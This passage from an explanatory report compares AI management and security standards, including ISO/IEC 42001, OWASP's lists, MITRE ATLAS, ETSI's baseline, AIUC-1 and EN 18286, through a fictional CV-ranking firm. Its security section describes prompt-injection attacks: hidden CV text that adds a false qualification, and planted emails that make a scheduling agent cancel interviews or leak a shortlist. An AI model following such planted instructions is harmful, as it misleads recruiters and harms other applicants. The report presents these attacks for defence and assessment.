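| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes | Applicants can spot errors in their table that Larkfield's tests miss, and had no way to report them |
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use of AI systems | No | Within the scope, Larkfield makes and sells the ranking software but does not use it. Recruiters at its customers do, and A.10.4 covers Larkfield's dealings with customers |

The second reason will no longer apply if Larkfield's own personnel department starts ranking applicants with the software, because the company will then be a user and will have to revisit the exclusion. An auditor could check whether this has happened by asking how Larkfield hired its last five employees.

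Finally, a designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. If the new list of qualifications lowers the error rate to 0.5%, that manager at Larkfield must sign off on a system that still misses the diploma of one foreign-trained nurse in 200.

### A major nonconformity

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Auditors call it major when it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, for instance because it raises serious doubt about whether a process works at all. A missing date on one test report would normally be minor.

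Suppose Larkfield switched to a new version of the language model three times last year. Its own procedure requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment each time. The auditor asks for the three sets of records, but the team skipped the assessments because it was busy and the new versions seemed fine. This is a major nonconformity under clause 8, because Larkfield did not follow its procedure and so cannot know whether its controls still work.

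The finding would stand even if the newest version made no errors. However, the 14 missing qualifications in 200 CVs were not in themselves a nonconformity, because Larkfield had found the problem, compared it with its criteria and started to treat it.

### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 devotes roughly half a page to how a company should assess impacts. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), contains more than thirty pages of guidance on the same task, including a seven-page template. Separate annexes explain how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO/IEC 23894. Like ISO/IEC 23894, it is only guidance, although the law firm CMS describes its contents as "requirements" in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. If Larkfield wrote its own template, an auditor could object only if the result fell short of ISO/IEC 42001.

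Much of the guidance is about when to do an assessment and whom to involve. CMS lists design, deployment and significant changes as times to do one, and a change can be a new group of users or a new law as well as a new model. Larkfield's first customer in Singapore would be a reason to repeat the assessment, because the guidance covers regions and languages, and the software may never have processed a CV from Singapore. ISO/IEC 42005 also recommends consulting the people the system affects, which for Larkfield means some job applicants as well as recruiters.

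Companies should also set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and decide in advance who must approve them. Larkfield might classify any use that affects whether someone gets or keeps a job as sensitive, and require the chief executive's signature. A separate heading in the template covers unintended uses. A customer could run its own employees' CVs through the software and dismiss those with the lowest scores. Larkfield did not intend the scores for this purpose and has tested them only on applicants. Without this heading, the product manager could easily have missed it.

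The assessment also covers benefits, and an annex provides a taxonomy of both benefits and harms. Including benefits makes sense, since a recruiter without the software might read only the first twenty CVs to arrive. But an assessor could also list enough benefits to make the harms look small. Faster hiring mostly benefits employers, while it is applicants who lose interviews, so a table comparing benefits and harms needs to show who receives each.

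### Why security teams often do the work

Companies that already have an information security management system under ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise most of ISO/IEC 42001. Menhinick and Faini (2026), two Oracle employees describing their company's certification in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers*, write that its structure is largely based on ISO/IEC 27001. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, disagrees and calls the two standards siblings. ISO uses a common template for all its management system standards, with identical clause numbers and much identical text, which could explain the similarity even if neither standard was based on the other.

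*LAAF* is right about the clauses, but the template does not explain the list of reference controls or the statement of applicability. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, follows the same template and has neither. ISO/IEC 27001 has both and uses them as ISO/IEC 42001 does: the company determines its controls, compares them with an Annex A and justifies what it leaves out. The Oracle employees' description fits this part of the design better.

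The similarity saves work. Menhinick and Faini report that a company can reuse its existing policies, governance structures, audit programmes and document templates. According to *TVS Sidekick* (2025), TVS SCS UK, a logistics company that built an AI assistant for its staff, first mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to the standards it already followed. It also aligned its ISO/IEC 27001 processes for data management and cybersecurity with those requirements. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) even suggests that a company with a security management system can add one for AI "with minimal effort".

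That is true of the paperwork. If Larkfield's security manager already runs internal audits and management reviews, she can add AI to the agenda of both. The assessments are harder to transfer. Information security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Larkfield could keep every CV secret, unaltered and available, and the scoring model could still give women lower scores for career breaks. This involves no attacker and is not a fault that a security specialist would normally look for. The security manager will need help from someone who understands the model and someone who understands hiring. A small company that gives her the whole job because she knows the template may get a well-organised management system but a superficial impact assessment.

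### Who decides what is acceptable?

A company seeking certification defines its own scope, sets its own risk criteria, selects its own controls and approves the risks that remain. One objection is that the company can therefore be as lenient as it likes. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have risk criteria but, like ISO/IEC 23894, does not supply them. It also lets the company choose a view of risk that suits its context, though it mentions that the company could use a definition from its sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing about safety in standards.

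*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems by testing them statistically against a stated failure rate, and says a certificate is "only as meaningful as the threshold it certifies against". It adds that the threshold should be public and that the process behind it should be defensible to the people the system affects, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains neither condition.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) makes much the same criticism of ISO and IEC's view of risk as the Joint Research Centre does. The criticism is less fair to ISO/IEC 42001 than to the older guidance, since a company cannot be certified without a process for assessing impacts on people. But the company only has to *consider* the results, so it complies with the clause even if it finds a serious harm, considers it and formally accepts the remaining risk.

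Defenders of the standard can reply that auditors can challenge the company's choices, including its scope. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority and one of the certifiers Larkfield could hire, reviews the scope definition before it examines how the management system works in practice. If Larkfield had left the scoring model out of its scope, an auditor could point out that this model determines who gets an interview, and ask how the company considered applicants' interests when it set the scope.

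Auditors can also challenge the criteria. Repeated risk assessments should be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A criterion such as "no serious unfairness to applicants" would probably fail this test, because two managers could apply it to the same data and disagree. The criteria must also fit the company's policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including the law. If Larkfield's policy promised equal treatment for men and women but its criteria allowed a large gap between them, the auditor could report the contradiction.

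An auditor can also check reasons and evidence. Suppose Larkfield had excluded control A.8.3 because "applicants are not our customers". The auditor could answer that applicants are interested parties under the standard's definition, and that Larkfield's impact assessment lists them as the people harmed by its errors. If Larkfield states that it tests every release, the auditor can pick a release and ask for the test report.

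This reply works against criteria that are missing, vague or contradictory, but not against criteria that are clear and lax. The competitor's managers approved a limit of 75 lost jobs in 500 CVs, which two assessors would apply in the same way. If the company's policy commits it only to "commercially reasonable accuracy" and no law sets a stricter limit, the auditor has no clause to cite. She may think the limit is far too high, and may even say so informally, but she cannot make it a nonconformity.

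A buyer can learn more by asking for the documents behind the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate has to name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the bank can ask both suppliers for that version, along with their risk criteria and latest test results. It would then see limits of 5 and 75, and error counts of 4 and 60. Neither supplier has to provide all of this, but a bank with a large contract to offer can insist. The applicants are in a weaker position, because the company decides whether they are an appropriate audience for its impact assessment, and most of them do not know that the assessment exists.

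## Security standards and control lists for AI systems

Most of the harms discussed so far are accidents, but security specialists also have to deal with people who want a system to go wrong. One of Larkfield's applicants might add an instruction to her CV, invisible to a recruiter, for the language model to record a qualification she does not have. This is prompt injection, the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

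Specialists use four kinds of document to defend AI systems against attacks. Catalogues describe the attacks, ranked lists help a team decide which weaknesses to deal with first, and control sets list measures to take. The fourth kind, standards with requirements, is the only one that allows an assessor to conclude that a company has failed to conform.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups them by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve, such as stealing data) and technique (how the attacker does it). The July release of *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics. Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051 and has three forms. In the direct form, a user enters the malicious text. In the indirect form, the model picks it up from another source, such as a website or database. In the triggered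 form, a user's action or another event activates it.

A specialist would probably classify the attack by Larkfield's applicant as indirect because she is not a user of the language model, but another could call it direct because she submits the text herself. The label matters because MITRE gives each entry a maturity grade. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE grades prompt injection in general and its direct form as realized, but the indirect and triggered forms only as demonstrated.

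*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity. If Larkfield's engineers looked only at realized techniques, they would see the general entry but could miss the form they are most likely to face.

ATLAS now has monthly releases. The latest phase of a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, according to Cunningham and Dotter. Defenders can use the catalogue to find steps common to many attacks. In February, MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's researchers matched the agent's behaviour to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, since blocking one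 can stop several attacks. ATLAS also lists mitigations, but it is a reference rather than a set of requirements, so a company cannot conform to it.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications in early August. SC Media gives the ten entries in order. Invicti, a company that sells security-testing software, compares them with those in the previous edition in its blog post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

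| 2026 | 2025 | Weakness | What it could mean at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A hidden line in a CV changes the applicant's table |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | One applicant's details appear in another's table |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model can change the applicant database, although it only needs to read one CV |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The rented model or another outside component has a flaw |
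| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data used to train the language model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Someone uploads thousands of enormous CVs and runs up the bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model invents a dismissal |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An applicant gets the model to reveal Larkfield's instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Very little, unless Larkfield adds a searchable store of old CVs |
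| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Larkfield's website runs harmful code that the model has copied into a table |

For the first time, OWASP checked its experts' vote against a record of incidents. Invicti reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

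Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts overrated the danger or if the databases tended to miss this kind of attack. They would probably miss it at Larkfield, because an applicant who got an interview through a hidden line is unlikely to report it as a software vulnerability.

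Misinformation, by contrast, was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and ended up seventh. Larkfield's own tests also found this kind of error. Its language model left out a foreign nursing qualification in 14 of 200 CVs, with no attacker involved. If the company worked through the OWASP list in order, it would deal with hidden text long before the missing qualifications. The list ranks risks for language-model applications in general, so a company's own test results are better evidence about its product.

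OWASP first published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The agent list covers models that use tools, remember things between sessions and act on their own, whereas the older list covers models that are components of a larger application, like Larkfield's CV reader. One entry is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. Prompt injection is an obvious way to do that, so a company that uses both lists will find much the same problem in each.

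### Control sets

Google later added a map of risks and controls to the principles of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). The map pairs prompt injection with checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and with adversarial training and testing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the far more detailed AI Controls Matrix, which had 243 control objectives in 18 domains when it came out in July 2025.

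NIST's control overlays adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as a single agent or a fine-tuned predictive model. They should suit US federal agencies, which already work from that catalogue. NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025. The Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

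OWASP also has a collection of controls, the AI Exchange. For threats that arrive through a model's input, OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* includes controls on the handling of input and output, limits on unwanted model behaviour, and logging. Larkfield might apply them to its CV reader like this:

- **Input:** the software turns each CV into an image and passes on only the text that a person could see.
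- **Output:** the table has fixed fields, and the software flags any qualification that does not appear in the visible text.
- **Limits:** the model receives one CV at a time and has no access to email or the applicant database.
- **Logging:** Larkfield keeps each CV with its table so that an engineer can investigate a complaint.

None of these controls depends on the model recognising an attack. This fits OWASP's main advice on prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises as assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and where its output can go. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has since taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated document meant to help companies enforce such restrictions while an agent is running.

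### ETSI's baseline and ISO/IEC 27090

The requirements in ETSI's standard come from a voluntary UK government code of practice. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the government, Sotiropoulos says the code would be the basis of an ETSI specification. ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes a consultation that included national standards bodies from more than 30 countries. The government now plans to align its code with the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

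ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, each divided into provisions, which run from design to the disposal of old models. Larkfield would be both a "developer", because it builds the system, and a "system operator", because it runs the system for its customers. Prompt injection appears by name only in the introduction. However, ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted input, which clearly includes it. Four mandatory provisions bear on the attack:

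- Developers and operators must design and build systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" (5.1.2-2).
- They must give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of those permissions (5.1.2-6).
- Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users (5.1.3-2).
- Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1).

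An assessor could check the provision on permissions by comparing what the language model can access with what it needs. The provision on unresolved threats is also easy to check. Larkfield cannot rule out prompt injection, so recruiters should have received a notice about it, and the assessor can ask to see the notice.

The word "withstand" is much harder to apply. Suppose a Larkfield engineer plants hidden instructions in 200 CVs and 4 of the tables change. Assessors might disagree about whether the company should pass, and one who wrote cleverer instructions might change 30 tables. ETSI does not set a number of attacks or a pass mark in the provision. It refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformity, but techUK reported in January 2026 that this was still in development.

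Other provisions leave far less to the assessor's judgment. For example, a developer that supplies model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let the recipient verify that a file is authentic. Two assessors would almost always agree on whether a company had done so. So a report that Larkfield meets ETSI's standard would combine some very repeatable findings with others that depend heavily on who checked.

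Some of the provisions most relevant to an outside check are only recommendations. ETSI says that companies "should" use independent security testers, and that developers "should" evaluate whether a model's outputs give users unintended influence over the system. The standard's categories of people also leave out job applicants. They are not end-users, because recruiters use the software, and they are not "affected entities", because the definition covers those who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. This looks like a drafting error, since the category's name suggests that it should include people who are directly affected, such as an applicant who loses an interview.

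ISO/IEC 27090, a draft in 2025, also covers security threats to AI systems. Its title describes it as guidance, so it is closer in use to a control set than to ETSI's standard.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It has requirements that a company can fail, though it is not a standard in the formal sense because AIUC is not a recognised standards body. The requirements fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some call for documents, such as an incident response plan. Others call for an outside party to test, for example, whether the agent resists hostile input, invents facts or misuses its tools.

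Suppose Larkfield, whose CV reader is not an agent, adds a scheduling agent that reads applicants' emails and books interviews in recruiters' calendars. An applicant could hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent cancel a rival's interview or reveal who else is on the shortlist. A tester would send the agent hundreds of hostile emails and count how often it did something it should not.

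An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, but the company must have the agent tested again at least every three months to keep it. This makes sense for a product whose underlying model may change several times a year. If Larkfield's supplier released a new model in February, the spring test could expose a weakness that an annual audit in January could not have found.

Repeated tests are also hard to compare. If the testers send the same emails every quarter, fewer attacks may succeed only because Larkfield has learned to block those emails. If they write new ones, the number of successful attacks may change because the new emails are better or worse. A tester could use both a fixed set and a new set each quarter and report the results separately.

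AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, and the results of the audit and tests inform the cover. If the tests are too easy, an insurer that has to pay when an agent fails loses money, while an ordinary certifier does not. This is a good reason to take the tests seriously, but only for losses that lead to claims. A customer whose confidential files the assistant sends to a stranger will probably claim, but an applicant whose interview disappears from the calendar may assume that the employer lost interest and never claim.

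### Mapping one control to several documents

All these documents overlap, and their publishers have produced many tables showing where. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list has an appendix that matches its ten risks with nine other documents, including ATLAS, the NIST framework and the AI Controls Matrix. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced a separate crosswalk to security, risk and compliance frameworks. ETSI has mapped its standard to the AI Act, NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines.

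The saving is real. Larkfield's security manager can do one piece of work, file it once and use it to answer several customers. Part of her own table might look like this:

| Larkfield's evidence | OWASP entry | ETSI provision | What the match does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of what the language model can access | Excessive agency | 5.1.2-6 | ETSI also requires a risk assessment of the permissions |
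| A test with hidden instructions in 200 CVs | Prompt injection | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.5-1 | Whether 4 changed tables are too many, and whether better attacks would change more |
| A notice to recruiters | Prompt injection | 5.1.3-2 | The notice does not stop any attacks |

Published mappings are more likely to lack the last column than any other. A match usually means only that two items concern the same subject, so evidence for one may not be enough for the other. If Larkfield has the list of permissions but no risk assessment, it has followed OWASP's advice to limit permissions but fails ETSI's provision.

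A mapping can also make thin evidence look substantial. When the test on 200 CVs is matched to five documents, all five assurances depend on that one test, and all five are wrong if the engineer used only clumsy attacks. Agreement between the documents does not mean that several groups reached the same conclusion independently, because ETSI's standard refers to ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and SAIF, and OWASP's list refers to ATLAS.

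Mappings also go out of date. OWASP ties its appendix to particular versions of the other documents, so its references stay correct for those versions. But ATLAS changes every month, so by the end of the year a team that relies on the August appendix may miss several months of new techniques.

The first list is a great help to a small team. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". The fifth list, the AI Controls Matrix, is less likely to help. If Larkfield's security manager spent only fifteen minutes on each of its 243 objectives, she would need about 61 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work, not including time to fix any problems.

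She could reasonably use ETSI's standard as her main list, because it has requirements and is free to download. The OWASP list would help her check for weaknesses she had missed, and an engineer could consult ATLAS when designing tests. She could leave the other documents until a customer asked for one, but customers do ask, and each may prefer a different document. ETSI argues that its standard will lower compliance costs for businesses. That could well happen if buyers accept it in place of other lists, but costs will go up if they add it to the questionnaires they already send.

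### Can a control be effective if the attack still works?

No known defence stops prompt injection completely. Whether a control can still count as effective depends on what it is supposed to achieve.

A filter can be effective against casual cheating but of little use against a persistent attacker. Suppose it catches 95% of hidden instructions. If 100 applicants each try once, about 5 succeed instead of 100. But if one attacker can try 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the true figure may be higher.

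A control that limits the damage does not depend on the attacker's skill in the same way. If the language model has no connection to the applicant database, a hidden instruction to delete the database will fail however well the attacker words it. OWASP, which Invicti quotes, advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

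ETSI's wording is less consistent. It requires companies to build systems that withstand attacks, but warns in another provision that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place. These provisions are consistent only if "withstand" means less than stopping every attack. ETSI also lets operators choose controls based on the controls' cost and the company's risk tolerance, so an assessor may again have to accept a limit that the company set for itself.

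A control would be easier to judge if the company stated which consequence it prevents and how often it may fail. Larkfield could promise that no CV can change another applicant's table, and an engineer could verify this by confirming that the model processes each CV separately and keeps no memory between them. The company could promise only a maximum rate for changes to an applicant's own table, such as 4 in 200 under a named set of attacks.

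OWASP's principle also works less well for a ranking tool than for an agent. Larkfield can take away an agent's access to files it does not need, but the CV reader is meant to let the text of a CV influence the ranking. If a hidden line adds a false qualification to the table, the ranking already relies on false information. A recruiter can limit the damage by checking the original CVs of the top twenty applicants before inviting anyone. If the applicant in fourth place turns out to have no nursing diploma, the recruiter can remove that applicant and consider the one in 21st place.

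## European harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are voluntary, like ISO/IEC 42001, but under Article 40 of the AI Act a company that follows one gains the presumption of conformity. By late October 2026, the only AI standard with this effect was EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system.

### From request to citation

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no figure for software that ranks job applicants. The Commission relies on harmonised standards for such details. EN 18286 is the only one to have completed the process, so its dates give an idea of how long that takes.

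| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | 22 May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in the joint committee | October 2024 to October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

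The request lists the subjects the Commission wants covered and sets a deadline. It also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and groups that represent society at large.

The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, drafts the harmonised standards. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the committee's approval of the EN 18286 project to October 2024, seventeen months after the request. The gap may be partly because ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard, seemed a possible candidate. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The working group agreed unanimously on a draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which helps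 to run the committee's group on inclusiveness.

Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every existing draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

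The enquiry and the formal vote work much as they do at ISO. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC and a network of equality bodies, could comment in the enquiry on EN 18286 but could not vote.

The European Commission then reviews the finished standard against a checklist, which it describes in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing that a product meets the law. These criteria are close to reliability and validity, so a harmonised standard should in principle be easier to check consistently than the documents Larkfield has dealt with so far.

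Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission cited EN 18286 even though its enquiry draft had clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The draft included these clauses because the article of the Act that the standard supports regulates the provider's organisation.

The Commission cites a standard by adopting a decision, which is recorded as a short entry in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, identifies the decision for EN 18286 as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards bodies deliver nothing usable, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also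 give a presumption of conformity. In its reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage.

### What the presumption covers and how an authority can rebut it

Every standard proposed for citation in the Official Journal of the European Union needs an Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. A company that follows those clauses gets the presumption of conformity only for those articles.

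In March 2028, say, a rejected applicant complains to the Irish authority that enforces the Act, and Larkfield answers that it follows EN 18286. Without the standard, Larkfield would have to explain why its own way of organising the work satisfies the law. With it, the company can point to the clauses and its records, and the authority has to find something wrong. It has several ways to do so:

- Larkfield did not really follow the standard. If it switched to a new language model without the review that the standard requires for changes, it cannot rely on the presumption.
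- The complaint concerns something else. EN 18286 gives no presumption about the accuracy of the ranking, for instance.
- The standard falls short of the Act. Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible causes of non-compliance, so an authority can blame the standard itself.

Even if all three fail, Article 82 allows an authority to order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

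The presumption also applies only under the AI Act. If the applicant sued an employer under Irish equality law, the employer could offer Larkfield's records as evidence, but a court would not have to presume that the ranking was lawful.

### Missed deadlines, a shortcut and a postponement

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and in June the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. Both dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. A presentation to the Council of the EU on the committee's work attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of writing the first standards of their kind, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before.

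The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. Under the package, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". It also allowed a draft that passed its public enquiry to be published without a formal vote.

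ISO and IEC also let a draft skip the final vote, but only if nobody makes technical changes to it after the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, said that if they skip the vote under the October package, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC might therefore publish the standard on bias with a serious mistake that an equality body had reported on time.

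Committee members protested within days. Bertuzzi's *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (2025) reported strong opposition from the specialists doing the work. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) summarises a letter in which leaders of several projects argued that using handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the fast-tracked drafts included those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which the committee was finding it particularly hard to agree.

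CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan that was meant to take the experts' concerns into account. The reply addresses the complaint about the drafting group reasonably well, since somebody has to write a first draft and the whole working group still sees it. But it does not address the postponed comments, and an open enquiry is much less useful to respondents if their objections cannot change the version that companies will use.

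EN 18286 does not seem to have skipped the formal vote, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that one closed on 11 June 2026.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard was ready as that date approached. On 16 June, Parliament adopted its position on a law to change this timetable, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its recitals give the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

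The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Larkfield therefore has sixteen more months to comply, and its applicants have to wait that much longer for the protection.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to the European standards system as a whole. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The proposal includes clearer deadlines, clearer rules on common specifications, and a role for other organisations that develop standards. EN 18286 was quick by comparison, taking two years from project approval to citation.

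### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The enquiry draft follows the article closely. The final text may differ in places, but the table shows roughly what Larkfield would need.

| Article 17 calls for | Draft clause | What Larkfield might show |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 | A list of the legal requirements and how it meets each one |
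| Control of design, testing and validation | 8.3, 8.4 | The career-break test, and the name of the person who reviews the result |
| Data management | 8.5 | A record of which customers' hiring decisions trained the scoring model |
| Risk management | 8.1 | The entry on career breaks in its risk register |
| Monitoring after release | 9.4 | Monthly counts of applicants' corrections to their tables |
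| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | A procedure for telling the authority if the ranking turns out to discriminate |
| Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | The contract that keeps the old language model available for six months |
| Clear responsibilities | 5.3 | A chart that shows who can stop a release |

EN 18286 concerns procedures. The requirements for the product itself are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could follow every clause of EN 18286 and still sell a product that is too inaccurate to comply with Article 15.

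Article 11, on technical documentation, falls between the two. The documentation has to show that the system meets the product requirements. Draft EN 18286 has clauses on keeping documents (4.5) and on product documentation (8.7), so Larkfield can use it to decide who writes the file, who approves it and when to update it. But the file also has to contain evidence that the standard cannot supply, such as test results and a description of the data, and even a well-kept file may record a bad result.

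Both articles make allowances for a firm of sixty people. Small and medium-sized companies may provide the technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and assessors must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies. The effort Article 17 requires should be proportionate to the provider's size, but the level of protection must stay the same.

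Under the draft, the provider must choose an approach to each product requirement from a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, common specifications, another standard, or its own technical solution. No product standards have been cited and there are no common specifications, so Larkfield can choose only between the last two. It could use its career-break test to help show that it has looked for bias, but it would have to justify both the test and the limit of 20 in 1,000 without a presumption of conformity.

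### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 will recognise much of the draft EN 18286, which has an annex matching the clauses of the two standards. The main difference is that the draft uses the AI Act's meaning of risk, where harm means damage to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. Larkfield's own business losses, such as lost customers and legal costs, do not count as harm under this definition.

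Under the notes on severity, a provider assessing risks to fundamental rights should also consider how many people's rights are at risk, whether anyone can put the harm right, and whether those affected are under 18 or otherwise especially at risk. The harm to the 500 women who miss an interview each year would rate as severe on the first two points, because there are many of them and an employer is unlikely to reopen a job it has already filled.

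EN 18286 also uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. Smith notes that this meaning surprises many people who do not know regulatory quality systems. Under EN 18286, fast rankings of job candidates that discriminate are of poor quality, even if the recruiter is delighted with them.

The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall aims of the two management systems. Smith adds that a harmonised standard must not leave a provider to make arbitrary decisions, such as picking from a list of controls.

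The managers at Larkfield's competitor accept 75 lost jobs in 500 CVs. An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause to cite against this limit, which is clear but lax. Under EN 18286, the competitor has to tie its limit to the Act, and an authority can argue that an error in 15% of CVs is not an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But the provider still sets its own quality objectives and the Act gives no number, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about a limit of 20 in 500. A product standard would have to settle whether such a limit is acceptable.

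### The standards still in preparation

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the main drafts in July 2026. The prefix "pr" marks a standard that is not yet final.

| Draft | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
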